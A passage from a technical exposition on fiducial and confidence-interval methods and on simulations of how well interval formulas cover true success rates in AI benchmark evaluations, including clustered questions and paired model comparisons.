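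Selecting among earlier versions of a system can also distort the interval. Fisher wrote in 1935 that a fiducial distribution holds for all samples "without selection". Suppose a developer tests ten versions of a system on 20 fresh questions each, all with a true accuracy of 0.8, and reports only the version with the highest score. For a single version chosen in advance, the Clopper-Pearson interval contains 0.8 in 98% of tests. For the best of the ten, this falls to 89%, because the interval excludes 0.8 whenever any version gets all 20 right. A reader who sees only the winning score and its interval cannot tell which percentage applies.

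## Where the fiducial argument fails and how it has been repaired

Most objections to the fiducial argument are about the irrelevance condition. Neyman denied that Fisher had any logical justification for it, and later critics found cases where it is false. Statisticians have since proposed several replacements for the fiducial distribution, each with a different guarantee.

### Substituting numbers into a probability statement

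In 1955 Fisher accused Neyman of breaking the rules of deductive logic. Neyman agreed that the limits $M - ts$ and $M + ts$, calculated from a random sample, have a 95% probability of enclosing the mean $\mu$. But when a sample gave limits of 92.99 and 93.01, Neyman would not accept that

$$P(92.99 < \mu < 93.01) = 0.95.$$

Fisher thought this followed by simple substitution, as in a syllogism. Mayo (2016), in *Deconstructing the Fisher-Neyman Conflict Wearing Fiducial Glasses*, calls the step a fallacy and quotes the counterexample Neyman published in 1956, after a conversation with the statistician David Blackwell. If $X$ is normal with mean 0, then $P(X < 0) = 0.5$. If we then observe $X = 1.7$, the same substitution gives $P(1.7 < 0) = 0.5$, which is absurd.

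The counterexample shows that Fisher's conclusion does not follow by deduction. It doesn't show that 95% belief is unreasonable, because someone who sees 92.99 and 93.01 still does not know whether $\mu$ lies between them, whereas someone who sees 1.7 knows that $X$ is not negative. Dawid describes Fisher's step as an extra assumption of independence. It follows from the model that a pivot's distribution does not depend on the parameter, but Fisher also assumed that it does not depend on the data, which is the irrelevance condition in another form.

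### Lindley's result on Bayesian posteriors

In 1958 the statistician Dennis Lindley asked when a fiducial distribution could also have come from Bayes' theorem. Let $F(x;\theta)$ be the probability of a result of at most $x$, with $x$ and $\theta$ both continuous. The fiducial density is $-\partial F/\partial\theta$. With a prior $\pi(\theta)$, the Bayesian density is $\pi(\theta)\,(\partial F/\partial x)/m(x)$, where $m(x)$ is the density of $x$ averaged over the prior. The two agree when

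$$-\frac{1}{\pi(\theta)}\frac{\partial F}{\partial \theta} = \frac{1}{m(x)}\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}.$$

We can simplify this condition by rescaling the parameter to $\tau$, where $d\tau = \pi(\theta)\,d\theta$, and the data to $u$, where $du = m(x)\,dx$. The condition becomes $-\partial F/\partial\tau = \partial F/\partial u$, and only functions of $u - \tau$ satisfy it. Changing $\tau$ therefore shifts the distribution of $u$ without altering its shape, so this is a location model. The prior is flat on the $\tau$ scale.

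Seidenfeld's single measurement with normal error is a location model, so its fiducial distribution is the posterior from a flat prior on $\mu$. If no change of scale can turn a model into a location model, no prior gives the fiducial answer. Dawid adds that Hacking's likelihood version of irrelevance holds for a single parameter only if the model can be turned into a location model. Fisher's argument is safest where a Bayesian with a flat prior gets the same answer. In other models, his distribution cannot be an ordinary update of anyone's earlier beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage described the fiducial argument as an attempt to reach Bayesian conclusions without assuming a prior.

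Lindley's conditions exclude counts, but we can check the pass/fail case directly. For $k$ correct answers out of $n$, the likelihood is proportional to $p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$. The lower fiducial distribution, Beta($k$, $n-k+1$), is this likelihood multiplied by $1/p$, and the upper one, Beta($k+1$, $n-k$), is the likelihood multiplied by $1/(1-p)$. So each is a posterior from a prior whose total probability is infinite. The prior $1/p$ gives more weight to systems that nearly always fail, and $1/(1-p)$ to those that nearly always succeed. The Jeffreys prior, proportional to $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, is the geometric mean of the two. It is flat on the scale $\arcsin\sqrt p$, on which a large test is approximately a location model. This helps explain why fiducial and Jeffreys answers nearly agree on large benchmarks.

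### Fisher's defence and the Buehler-Feddersen subset

By 1956 Fisher had a new justification for applying a frequency to a single case. Zabell lists its three parts: a reference set of possible cases, the claim that the present case belongs to it, and the claim that nobody can recognize a subset that contains the case and has a different frequency. A 95% frequency over all samples is a poor guide if we can see that our sample is of a kind where the interval contains the truth only 80% of the time.

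Fisher said that there was no recognizable subset if the statistics used all the information in the sample and nobody had prior knowledge of the parameters. He had no proof, but he wrote in a 1955 letter to the statistician George Barnard that the point "can scarcely be disputed".

Seidenfeld distinguishes two policies on the burden of proof. A feature of the data can be treated as irrelevant until someone shows that it changes the frequency, or as relevant until someone shows that it doesn't. Fisher's confidence in the absence of a proof amounts to the first, more permissive policy. A developer also follows that policy when reporting a 95% interval without checking whether its coverage varies with the score.

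In 1963, Robert Buehler and Alan Feddersen found a recognizable subset for Student's $t$, Fisher's own example. They took two measurements from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance. The 50% interval then runs from the smaller measurement to the larger one. It covers the mean half the time because each measurement is equally likely to fall above or below the mean, so the two fall on opposite sides with probability 1/2. Fisher had used the same reasoning in 1945 to argue, from two given observations, that the median is below both with probability 1/4.

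Buehler and Feddersen looked only at samples whose mean is close to zero compared with their spread, which anyone can check from the data. Brown (1967), in *The Conditional Level of Student's t Test*, reports that coverage among these samples is above 51.8%, whatever the true mean and variance. The unconditional 50% is therefore the wrong figure for someone who has seen such a sample. Brown extended the result to all confidence levels and to larger samples. Using any other number chosen in advance instead of zero would give a similar subset.

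This refuted Fisher's claim, but it has little practical effect on the $t$ interval. The bound in the original case is less than two percentage points above the stated level, so the stated confidence is too low there. Robinson's *Properties of Student's t* proved that no system of bets that the stated confidence is too high can have a positive expected return for every value of the parameters. The stated confidence may therefore be too low after some samples, but no feature of the data can identify samples for which it is too high at every value of the parameters.

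### A perfect score on a short test

The normal interval for a test score has a recognizable subset in which it covers the true accuracy less often than its nominal confidence level. Suppose a system with a true accuracy of 0.95 answers 20 independent questions. It gets all of them right with probability $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 1, which excludes the true accuracy.

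| Score out of 20 | Share of tests if accuracy is 0.95 | Does the normal 95% interval contain 0.95? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35.8% | No |
| 16 to 19 | 63.9% | Yes |
| 15 or fewer | 0.3% | No |

The nominal 95% interval therefore covers the true accuracy only about 64% of the time. Coverage is 99.6% when the system gets at least one answer wrong and zero when it gets a perfect score. At a true accuracy of 0.99, 82% of tests produce perfect scores and overall coverage falls to 18%, so the interval performs worst for very reliable systems.

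If a tester offered bets at odds matching 95% confidence, an opponent who bet only after perfect scores would win every time, as long as the true accuracy was below 1.

After a perfect score, Wilson's interval runs from 0.84 to 1 and Clopper and Pearson's from 0.83 to 1. Once we know the score, these intervals also either contain the true accuracy or miss it. But which happens depends on the unknown accuracy, so an opponent who knows only the score cannot tell how to bet. A recognizable subset can discredit an interval by itself only if coverage within the subset is off in the same direction whatever the true value is. Otherwise the opponent also needs outside knowledge, such as the scores of earlier systems.

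### False confidence

A fiducial distribution can give misleading answers even when its intervals have the right coverage, because it also assigns probabilities to statements that are not intervals. Zabell points out that Fisher ran into this problem in 1935, when he began to treat fiducial distributions as ordinary probability distributions. The simplest example is the square of a mean. For Seidenfeld's single measurement $x$, the fiducial distribution of $\mu$ implies a mean of $x^2 + 1$ for $\mu^2$. But $x^2$ already exceeds $\mu^2$ by 1 on average, because the measurement error has variance 1. The fiducial calculation adds this variance a second time, so its answer is too large by 2 on average.

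Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, prove that every distribution of this kind gives high probability to some false statement. False confidence means assigning high probability, with high frequency, to a hypothesis that is false. Their theorem covers any rule that turns data into a probability distribution with a bounded density, whether it comes from a Bayesian prior or a fiducial argument. Choose any true value $\theta$, any small $\alpha$ and any frequency $q$ below 1. Then there is a set $A$ that does not contain $\theta$ for which

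$$P_\theta\bigl(\text{belief in } A \ge 1 - \alpha\bigr) \ge q.$$

The proof starts with a number $\eta$ that exceeds the peak of the density in at least a share $q$ of samples, and a neighbourhood $B$ around $\theta$ of size $\alpha/\eta$. In those samples, the belief in $B$ is at most its size times the peak height, and so at most $\alpha$. Probabilities are additive, so the beliefs in a statement and its negation sum to 1. The belief in the false statement that $\theta$ lies outside $B$ is therefore at least $1 - \alpha$. The proof holds for any sample size.

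For example, suppose a system with a true accuracy of 0.9 answers 2,000 questions. Its approximate fiducial distribution has a standard deviation near 0.0067 and a peak density of about 60, so the range from 0.8996 to 0.9004 gets less than 5% of the probability in practically every test. We would almost always be more than 95% sure that the accuracy is outside this range, even though the range contains it.

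This hypothesis is too trivial to matter, and critics have objected that the theorem concerns only hypotheses like it. The main reply to this objection is the satellite case.

Satellite operators must decide whether two objects are likely to collide. They estimate the distance between them at closest approach and calculate the probability that it is less than $R$, the combined radius of the two objects. Let $S$ be the standard deviation of the estimated position in each direction. The calculated probability of collision is highest when the best estimate is a direct hit, and even then it is only

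$$1 - e^{-R^2/(2S^2)}.$$

If $S$ is ten times $R$, the maximum collision probability is 0.5%, so the operator will be at least 99.5% confident of safety whatever the data, even if the satellites are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say ratios above ten are normal, because satellites are metres across and the errors are usually hundreds of metres. Worse tracking data therefore makes the satellites look safer, an effect engineers call probability dilution.

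A group at NASA treats a collision probability above 0.00044 as high risk, which is more cautious than taking the probabilities at face value. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold flags about 91% of impending collisions when $S/R$ is 10, but 65% when it is 20. Once $S/R$ exceeds about 34, the threshold flags none, because the highest possible probability is then below 0.00044. For a combined radius of five metres, this happens when errors exceed 170 metres.

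"The satellites will miss" is not a trivial hypothesis. But a Bayesian could answer that most close approaches end in a miss, so high confidence in safety is usually justified. That answer is about how often the method is wrong across all approaches, while false confidence is about how often it is wrong when the satellites are on a collision course. If one approach in a million is a collision course, an operator who always predicts a miss is almost always right but never detects a collision.

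*Possibilistic inferential models* (Martin, 2025) gives another case of false confidence, in which the hypothesis is an ordinary one-sided statement. The true regression line is $0.3 + 0.1x$, which crosses zero at $x = -3$, and the noise has variance 1. Martin simulated 1,000 data sets of 25 points each and calculated a standard Bayesian posterior for each. The posteriors often gave high probability to the false hypothesis that the crossing point is above $-1$. Martin conjectures that false confidence tends to arise for nonlinear functions of the parameters, such as the crossing point, which is a ratio of two parameters.

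Evaluation reports contain nonlinear functions too, such as the worst failure rate across several categories. Suppose a system fails 10% of the time in each of 20 categories, and a tester runs 100 tasks in each. The tester derives a separate fiducial distribution for each category, treats them as independent, and calculates the probability that any category has a failure rate above 12%. Each estimate has a standard error of 3 percentage points, and the fiducial distribution adds another 3 points of spread around it. Under the normal approximation, the fiducial probability that a given category's failure rate is above 12% averages about 0.32. The probability that none is above 12% therefore averages $0.68^{20}$, which is less than 0.1%. The tester will be almost certain that at least one category has a failure rate above 12%, even though all of them are at 10%. A Bayesian model that pooled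 information across categories could avoid this, but its prior would have to describe correctly how similar the categories are.

The theorem alone does not show that a given analysis is misleading, because the set it guarantees may be trivial. Balch and colleagues accept this and say that users must check in each case whether the affected statements matter to them.

### Confidence distributions

Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, argue that the satellite problem disappears if the analyst uses the right distribution. A confidence distribution $C(\delta \mid y)$ looks like a cumulative probability distribution for the parameter $\delta$, but its definition also requires that, at the true value $\delta_0$, $C(\delta_0 \mid Y)$ be uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 over repeated samples. All limits and intervals taken from its percentage points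 therefore have their stated coverage.

In their simplified version of the satellite problem, a measurement $y = (y_1, y_2)$ estimates the position of one object relative to the other, with a standard deviation of $\sigma$ in each direction. The parameter of interest is the true distance $\delta$. The Bayesian analysis starts with a distribution for the position and derives one for the distance. The confidence distribution starts with the observed distance $\lVert y\rVert$ instead:

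$$C(\delta \mid y) = P_\delta\bigl(\lVert Y\rVert \ge \lVert y\rVert\bigr).$$

The confidence distribution applies Fisher's 1930 method directly to the quantity of interest. Suppose the objects collide if the distance is below 2.00, the true distance is 1.99, $\sigma$ is 2.5 and the observed distance is 5. The Bayesian 90% interval is 2.01 to 9.57, which excludes a collision. The interval from the confidence distribution is 0 to 8.63, and the confidence in a collision is 22%. In simulations with a true distance of 1.99, the confidence distribution gave more than 95% confidence to a miss in only about 5% of data sets. The Bayesian method did so increasingly often as the noise increased.

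The guarantee covers limits and intervals for one chosen parameter. An analyst interested in another function of the parameters must derive a new confidence distribution for it, because the ordinary rules for transforming probabilities can destroy the coverage. Balch and colleagues' theorem still applies to anyone who reads a confidence distribution as a probability for arbitrary sets. Cunen and colleagues likewise limit their claim to "all interval statements". Pass/fail counts have no exact confidence distribution, for the same reason that they have no exact pivot.

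### Generalized fiducial inference

The statistician Jan Hannig and others have extended Fisher's argument to models that have no convenient pivot. Martin (2023), in *Fiducial inference viewed through a possibility-theoretic inferential model lens*, summarizes the method. It begins with an equation for how the data arise, $X = a(\theta, Z)$, where $Z$ is random with a known distribution. After observing $x$, the analyst draws new values of $Z$ and finds the $\theta$ that would have produced $x$ from each. Often no $\theta$ fits exactly. The analyst then keeps only the draws for which some $\theta$ comes within a distance $\varepsilon$ of the data, and lets $\varepsilon$ shrink to zero. Under suitable conditions the result has the density

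$$q_x(\theta) \propto L_x(\theta)\,J(x,\theta),$$

where $L_x$ is the likelihood and $J$ is a factor that comes from the equation. $J$ occupies the place of a prior, but the analyst does not choose it freely and it can depend on the data.

In a test of $n$ questions, this means drawing a random number between 0 and 1 for each question and counting the answer as correct if the number is at most $p$. If $k$ answers are correct, $p$ must lie between the $k$th and the $(k+1)$th smallest numbers. Those two numbers have the same Beta($k$, $n-k+1$) and Beta($k+1$, $n-k$) distributions that Fisher's method gave. The equation leaves a range of values for $p$, and the analyst needs a further rule to choose one.

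Under standard conditions, the generalized fiducial distribution approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate as the sample grows, just like a Bayesian posterior, so its intervals have approximately the stated coverage in large samples. This is enough for many analyses of large benchmarks, but there is no general guarantee for a 20-question test. Because the fiducial distribution is still a probability distribution, it is also open to false confidence for some hypotheses at any sample size.

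### Martin's possibilistic inferential models

Martin repairs the argument by giving up additivity. His inferential models assign each hypothesis a lower and an upper probability. The lower probability measures how strongly the data support the hypothesis, and the upper measures how compatible the data are with it. If the data provide little information, a hypothesis and its negation can both have low support.

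The construction starts with the relative likelihood, which compares how well a value $\theta$ explains the data $x$ with how well the best value does:

$$R(x,\theta) = \frac{L_x(\theta)}{\max_{\vartheta} L_x(\vartheta)}.$$

The possibility contour is the probability, if $\theta$ were true, of data that fit $\theta$ no better than the observed data:

$$\pi_x(\theta) = P_\theta\bigl\{R(X,\theta) \le R(x,\theta)\bigr\}.$$

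For example, the company that saw no failures in 300 trials of its agent can calculate the contour at a failure rate of 1%, assuming the trials are independent with the same failure rate $\theta$. The likelihood of no failures is $(1-\theta)^{300}$, which is highest at $\theta = 0$, where it equals 1. The relative likelihood at 1% is therefore $0.99^{300} = 0.049$.

We then need every other count that fits a 1% rate at least as badly. The expected number of failures is 3, so the other candidates are high counts. Eight failures have a relative likelihood of 0.056, which is a slightly better fit than no failures, and nine have 0.019, which is worse. The contour includes zero failures and all counts from nine up:

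$$\pi(0.01) = P(X = 0) + P(X \ge 9) = 0.049 + 0.004 \approx 0.053.$$

| Failure rate | Possibility after no failures in 300 trials |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.00 |
| 0.5% | 0.24 |
| 1% | 0.053 |
| 2% | 0.002 |

The upper probability of a hypothesis is the contour's highest value among the rates that the hypothesis includes. The lower probability is 1 minus the upper probability of its negation. "The failure rate is at least 1%" has an upper probability of 0.053 and a lower probability of 0. Its negation, "the failure rate is below 1%", has an upper probability of 1 and a lower probability of 0.947. The two lower probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remaining 0.053 is not assigned to either hypothesis.

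The contour limits false confidence because it is a p-value. At the true $\theta$, it is $\alpha$ or less in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of samples. If a hypothesis is false, its negation includes the true $\theta$, so the hypothesis has a lower probability of at most $1 - \pi_x(\theta)$. That lower probability can exceed 0.95 only when the contour at the true value is below 0.05, which happens in at most 5% of samples. The bound is the same for every false hypothesis, so the guarantee holds for all of them at once, even one picked after seeing the data, and for samples of any size. The rates whose possibility is at least 0.05 also form a 95% confidence set, which in the example runs from 0 to about 1.02%.

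The size of a hypothesis has no effect on its upper probability. After 300 trials with no failures, "the failure rate is not exactly 0.1%" has a lower probability of 0, whereas any continuous distribution would give it a probability of 1. In the example with 20 categories, a contour for all the failure rates together would strongly support the existence of a weak category when there is none in at most 5% of evaluations.

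The repair makes conclusions less definite. Martin notes that a method can avoid false confidence by always reporting a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1, so a guarantee against false confidence does not by itself make a method useful. Martin cites a theorem that the contour becomes efficient in large samples, but with little data both a hypothesis and its negation may have almost no support.

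### Replies to Martin

Cui and Hannig (2022), in *Demystifying Inferential Models*, argue that inferential models can be viewed as confidence curves based on fiducial distributions. A confidence curve, $|1 - 2C(\theta)|$, shows which values lie inside the interval at each level. For a single normal measurement of 7, Martin's contour is

$$\pi(\mu) = P(|Z| \ge |7 - \mu|),$$

where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. This equals 1 minus the confidence curve, so it is the same picture turned upside down. Cunen and colleagues also note that their confidence in a collision matches the result from an earlier version of Martin's method.

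Martin accepts much of this. For models with enough symmetry, he proves that the fiducial distribution is the ordinary probability distribution that best approximates the contour, and says this explains why fiducial limits have the right coverage. But the match can fail for a function of the parameters, such as the distance between two satellites. So Cui and Hannig have a strong case when a tester reports only confidence limits for one success rate. Martin's more elaborate method becomes useful when the tester wants to judge many different hypotheses from the same results.

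Michael Evans raises a more basic objection in a review of Martin's *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference* (2019). He treats evidence as a change in belief. If trials lower our confidence that an agent's failure rate is acceptable from 98% to 96%, they are evidence against that claim, even though we still believe it. Fiducial inference starts without a prior, so there is no earlier belief to compare the result with, and Evans thinks it therefore confuses evidence with belief. He also requires that every ingredient of an analysis can be checked against the data. Statisticians can check a model, or check whether a prior conflicts with the data, but he sees no way to check the choice of a pivot or of the random sets in Martin's original construction.

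The contour version addresses part of this, since it needs only the model and a way to rank parameter values. Martin prefers to rank them by relative likelihood, although he allows other rankings. Evans's point about evidence still holds for anyone with a credible prior, and results from earlier systems may provide one. A company testing a new kind of agent might have no comparable results to start from, which is the situation Fisher and Martin both had in mind.

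### Predicting whether an interval contains the truth

Giordano's proposal to test irrelevance by prediction applies to any of these methods. *Fiducial inference and the interpretation of confidence intervals* divides irrelevance into two requirements. Our confidence must not depend on where the endpoints fall, and the data must contain nothing about the parameter beyond what the interval conveys. Both are hard to verify by argument alone, but if a program can predict from simulated data which intervals miss, irrelevance does not hold for that procedure.

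We can work out the result for the normal interval without training a program. If a system's accuracy is drawn uniformly between 0.8 and 1 and the system answers 20 questions, the nominal 95% interval contains the true accuracy about 73% of the time, so always predicting success is right about 73% of the time. Predicting a miss after a perfect score and success otherwise is right about 97% of the time. Among tests with at least one wrong answer, coverage is about 96%, close to the stated level, so nearly all the trouble comes from perfect scores. Wilson's interval doesn't have this weakness in the same simulation, where it contains the true accuracy about 98% of the time after a perfect score.

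The result depends on the range of accuracies in the simulation. If every simulated system had an accuracy between 0.6 and 0.8, Wilson's interval after a perfect score would always miss, since it starts at 0.84. A tester can try several plausible ranges and see whether the predictions still succeed. *Are confidence intervals inference?* also allows a tester to accept a slightly predictable interval if it is much easier to compute.

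Failure to predict is weaker evidence than success, because the program may be too crude to find a pattern or the simulation may leave out the feature that matters. For example, if the real questions share passages but the simulated ones are independent, the simulation will not produce the misses that shared passages cause.

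## Simulations of how often intervals contain the truth

A tester with a real benchmark can't check whether an interval contains the system's true success rate, because that rate is what the test is for. In a simulation, the researcher chooses the true rate, generates test results from it, and calculates an interval from each set of results. With $M$ simulated tests, the estimated coverage is the share of intervals that contain the truth:

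$$\hat C = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\{L_m \le \theta_m \le U_m\}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the true rate in test $m$, and $L_m$ and $U_m$ are the interval's limits. This estimate has sampling error. The software library *evalci* checks one of its interval methods on 200 simulated tests, so the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points if the true coverage is 95%. With 20,000 tests, the standard error would be about 0.15 points.

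### Miller's recommendations

When Miller published *Adding Error Bars to Evals* in 2024, most developers gave benchmark scores without any measure of uncertainty. Miller, who works at Anthropic, recommended methods that other sciences already used, nearly all of them based on the central limit theorem. For $n$ independent questions with scores $s_i$ and average $\bar s$, the standard error is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2},$$

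and the 95% interval is $\bar s \pm 1.96\,SE$. For answers marked right or wrong, this is almost the same as the normal interval from the binomial formula. Miller suggested printing the standard error in brackets under each score. Some companies have since drawn it as an error bar, and Arawjo (2026), in *Why AI developers should use confidence intervals, not standard errors*, objects that a bar of one standard error each way has a coverage of only about 68%.

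If questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage, Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c \Bigl(\sum_i (s_{i,c}-\bar s)\Bigr)^2}$$

The formula adds up the deviations from the average within each cluster $c$ before squaring them. The deviations accumulate if a system does unusually well on every question about a passage, and mostly cancel out if its answers are unrelated. On real results from Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the simple one for RACE-H, a set of reading questions. It was 1.88 times the simple one for MGSM, which has 250 mathematics problems, each in ten languages, and 3.05 times for DROP.

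To compare models A and B on the same questions, Miller analyses the difference in their scores question by question. The standard error of the average difference is

$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{SE_A^2 + SE_B^2 - 2\,r\,SE_A\,SE_B},$$

where $r$ is the correlation between the two models' scores. Miller illustrates this with two invented models, Galleon and Dreadnought. Dreadnought scores higher on two of three benchmarks, by 3.1 and 2.7 points, but both 95% intervals for the difference include zero. Galleon leads on the third by 2.5 points, with an interval of 1.2 to 3.8. The only clear difference therefore favours the model that lost on two benchmarks.

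Miller also gives a power calculation, which finds how many questions a test needs to detect a difference of $\delta$ between two models:

$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\bigl(\omega^2 + \sigma_A^2/K_A + \sigma_B^2/K_B\bigr)}{\delta^2}$$

In this formula, $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' expected scores. $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ measure how much each model's answers to the same question vary, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of answers per question. For a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection, the two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84. In one of Miller's examples, each model's score is its probability of the correct answer, so there is no variation between repeated answers. With $\omega^2 = 1/9$, detecting a 3-point difference then takes 969 questions, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000.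 If each model instead gives one answer per question, marked right or wrong, and $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are both 1/6, as in another of Miller's examples, the test needs about 3,900 questions.

### The 2025 test of these methods

Many benchmarks are far smaller than that, such as MLE-bench, which has 75 machine-learning competitions. Bowyer and colleagues therefore simulated small tests to see whether Miller's intervals still had their stated coverage. They drew 100 true success rates uniformly between 0 and 1. For each rate, they generated 200 datasets of each size (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 in all. They calculated intervals at 100 confidence levels from 80% to 99.5%. Repeating the experiment with five random seeds gave standard errors of about 0.1 percentage points or less for the coverage estimates.

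The simulations compared the normal interval with Bayesian credible intervals and the bootstrap, which draws new datasets from the observed answers with replacement and takes the middle 95% of the resulting scores. The simulations for single models also included the Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals.

The normal and bootstrap intervals contained the true rate less often than stated. With 100 questions, the 95% normal interval contained it 92.5% of the time. The interval shrinks to a single point at scores of 0 and 100. When true rates are uniformly distributed, all 101 possible scores are equally likely, so these two scores account for about 1.9 points of the 2.5-point shortfall. With only three questions, half of all tests end with every answer right or every answer wrong, so the normal interval's coverage cannot exceed 50%. The bootstrap interval does no better in these tests, because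 resampling identical answers always gives the same score.

Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval did well at all four sizes. The Bayesian interval is the middle 95% of a Beta($1+k$, $1+n-k$) distribution, where $k$ is the number of correct answers out of $n$. It uses a uniform prior, which in effect adds one right answer and one wrong one to the data. Wilson's 95% interval is centred at $(k+1.92)/(n+3.84)$, which is like adding nearly two of each. Both methods therefore allow for some errors even after a perfect score. For 18 right answers out of 20, the Bayesian limits match Wilson's to two decimal places.

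Clopper and Pearson's intervals were wider than necessary on average. The score is a whole number, so coverage jumps as the true rate changes. The method has to exceed 95% at nearly all other rates to keep its lowest coverage above 95%. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) found the same trade-off at fixed rates. Clopper-Pearson coverage was always at least 95%, while Wilson's intervals were slightly narrower and contained the true rate slightly less often.

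Miller assumed a large number of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues agree that his methods work on benchmarks with thousands. They give no minimum number of questions for the normal interval because it would depend on the case. Wilson's interval is nearly as easy to calculate and is no worse on large tests, so there is little reason to use the normal interval for a single pass rate.

### Too few clusters

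For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests of 2, 6, 20 and 60 passages with five questions each. A system had an overall accuracy $\theta$, and its accuracy $\theta_t$ on passage $t$ varied around that value:

$$\theta_t \sim \text{Beta}\bigl(d\theta,\; d(1-\theta)\bigr), \qquad d \sim \text{Gamma}(1,1)$$

A small $d$ makes the passages very different from one another. The Wilson and Clopper-Pearson intervals do not account for these differences, and their coverage was too low. Miller's clustered standard error also gave too little coverage when there were few passages. Only a Bayesian method that modeled the clusters had coverage close to the stated level at every size.

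The clustered formula fails on small tests because it estimates the variance from one squared total per cluster. With two passages of five questions, a system might get three right on each. Both totals are then zero, and so is the clustered standard error, even though the system got four questions wrong. The multiplier of 1.96 also treats the estimated variance as exact. The failure does not depend on the scores being right or wrong. If the passage averages were perfectly normal and all passages had the same number of questions, the coverage of the clustered interval would be as follows:

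| Number of clusters | Coverage of the 95% clustered interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 60% |
| 6 | 87% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 60 | 94% |

More questions about the same passages would not change these figures. A multiplier from Student's $t$ distribution and a small correction to the variance would restore 95% coverage in this idealized case, but with two clusters the multiplier is 12.7, which makes the interval too wide to be useful. Statisticians and economists have published corrections for clustered standard errors, although Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method for clustered test scores. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites two of these corrections, from 2002 and 2008.

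The simulated clusters were also quite strong. In this model, the correlation between two answers about the same passage is $1/(1+d)$, which averages about 0.6. We can compare this with Miller's real benchmarks, because for clusters of equal size $m$ and correlation $\rho$,

$$\left(\frac{SE_{\text{clustered}}}{SE}\right)^2 \approx 1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

Miller's ratios imply a correlation of roughly 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. The simulation is therefore a reasonable guide to a test like DROP, but it overstates the harm from ignoring clusters in a test like RACE-H.

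Agent tests can have several levels of clustering. *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2026) simulated a suite in which agents attempt each task repeatedly, in different configurations and scenarios, with success rates and noise taken from real evaluations. When the bootstrap resampled only the repeated attempts, its intervals contained the suite's true overall score 17% of the time. Coverage rose to 56% when it also resampled the configurations, and to 95% when it resampled the scenarios as well.

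### Comparing two models

A tester has to treat two models' results as independent when only their overall scores are public or when they answered different questions. Bowyer and colleagues simulated this case by drawing each model's true success rate separately from a uniform distribution. The normal interval for the difference contained the true value far too rarely on small tests. Replacing 1.96 with a multiplier from the $t$ distribution raised the coverage but made the intervals for the smallest tests more than 100 points wide.

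The simulations also covered the odds ratio, which divides one model's odds of success by the other's. The standard interval for it comes from Fisher's exact test and has guaranteed coverage, but it was infinitely wide in 43.5% of cases with three questions per model and in 1.9% with 100. The Bayesian intervals had close to the stated coverage for both measures.

When both models answer the same questions, the overall scores are not enough to determine the interval. Suppose model A gets 80 of 100 questions right and model B gets 70. Let $b$ be the number that only A gets right and $c$ the number that only B gets right. The difference is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

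$$SE_{A-B} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]}.$$

Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, affect this only through $n$. The table shows four ways the same two scores could arise.

| Only A right | Only B right | Correlation | Standard error | 95% interval for A's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | −0.33 | 7.0 | −3.7 to 23.7 |
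| 24 | 14 | 0 | 6.1 | −1.9 to 21.9 |
| 15 | 5 | 0.49 | 4.4 | 1.5 to 18.5 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.76 | 3.0 | 4.1 to 15.9 |

An analysis that ignores the pairing gives an interval of −1.9 to 21.9 in all four cases. This interval includes zero, so it misses a difference that the paired interval detects when the correlation is 0.49. The same questions are usually hard for different models, so pairing normally narrows the interval without requiring more data.

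The paired formula still relies on the normal approximation. If two models happen to agree on all 20 questions of a short test, $b$ and $c$ are zero and the interval shrinks to the single value zero. Bowyer and colleagues simulated paired tests in which the correlation between the models' underlying scores was usually positive and averaged one third. Coverage on small tests was much too low for all the non-Bayesian methods they tried, and they recommended a Bayesian method that models the correlation.

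Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested more alternatives and reached a different conclusion. An interval by Bonett and Price had better worst-case coverage than the paired Bayesian method and was much faster to calculate. The Bonett and Price method adds one imaginary question that only A gets right and one that only B gets right, then applies the normal formula. For the two models that agree on all 20 questions, the interval extends about 12.6 points either side of zero. Arawjo also reports that the paired Bayesian method gets worse beyond about 125 questions. A likely reason is that it draws 10,000 candidate parameter values from the prior and weights them by how well they fit the data, and few of them fit well in a larger test.

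### F-scores

Some evaluations measure how well a system finds relevant items, such as dangerous clauses in contracts. The $F_1$ score combines precision (the share of flagged items that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant items that the system flags). With $TP$ correct flags, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed items,

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}.$$

This is a ratio of counts, so the central limit theorem does not apply to it directly. The delta method gets around this by approximating the ratio with a straight line near the observed value, which leads to

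$$SE(F_1) = \sqrt{\frac{F_1(1-F_1)(2-F_1)}{2\,TP+FP+FN}}.$$

With 8 correct flags, 2 false alarms and 2 misses, $F_1$ is 0.8 and the standard error is 0.098, which gives an interval of 0.61 to 0.99. If the system makes no mistakes, the standard error is zero again.

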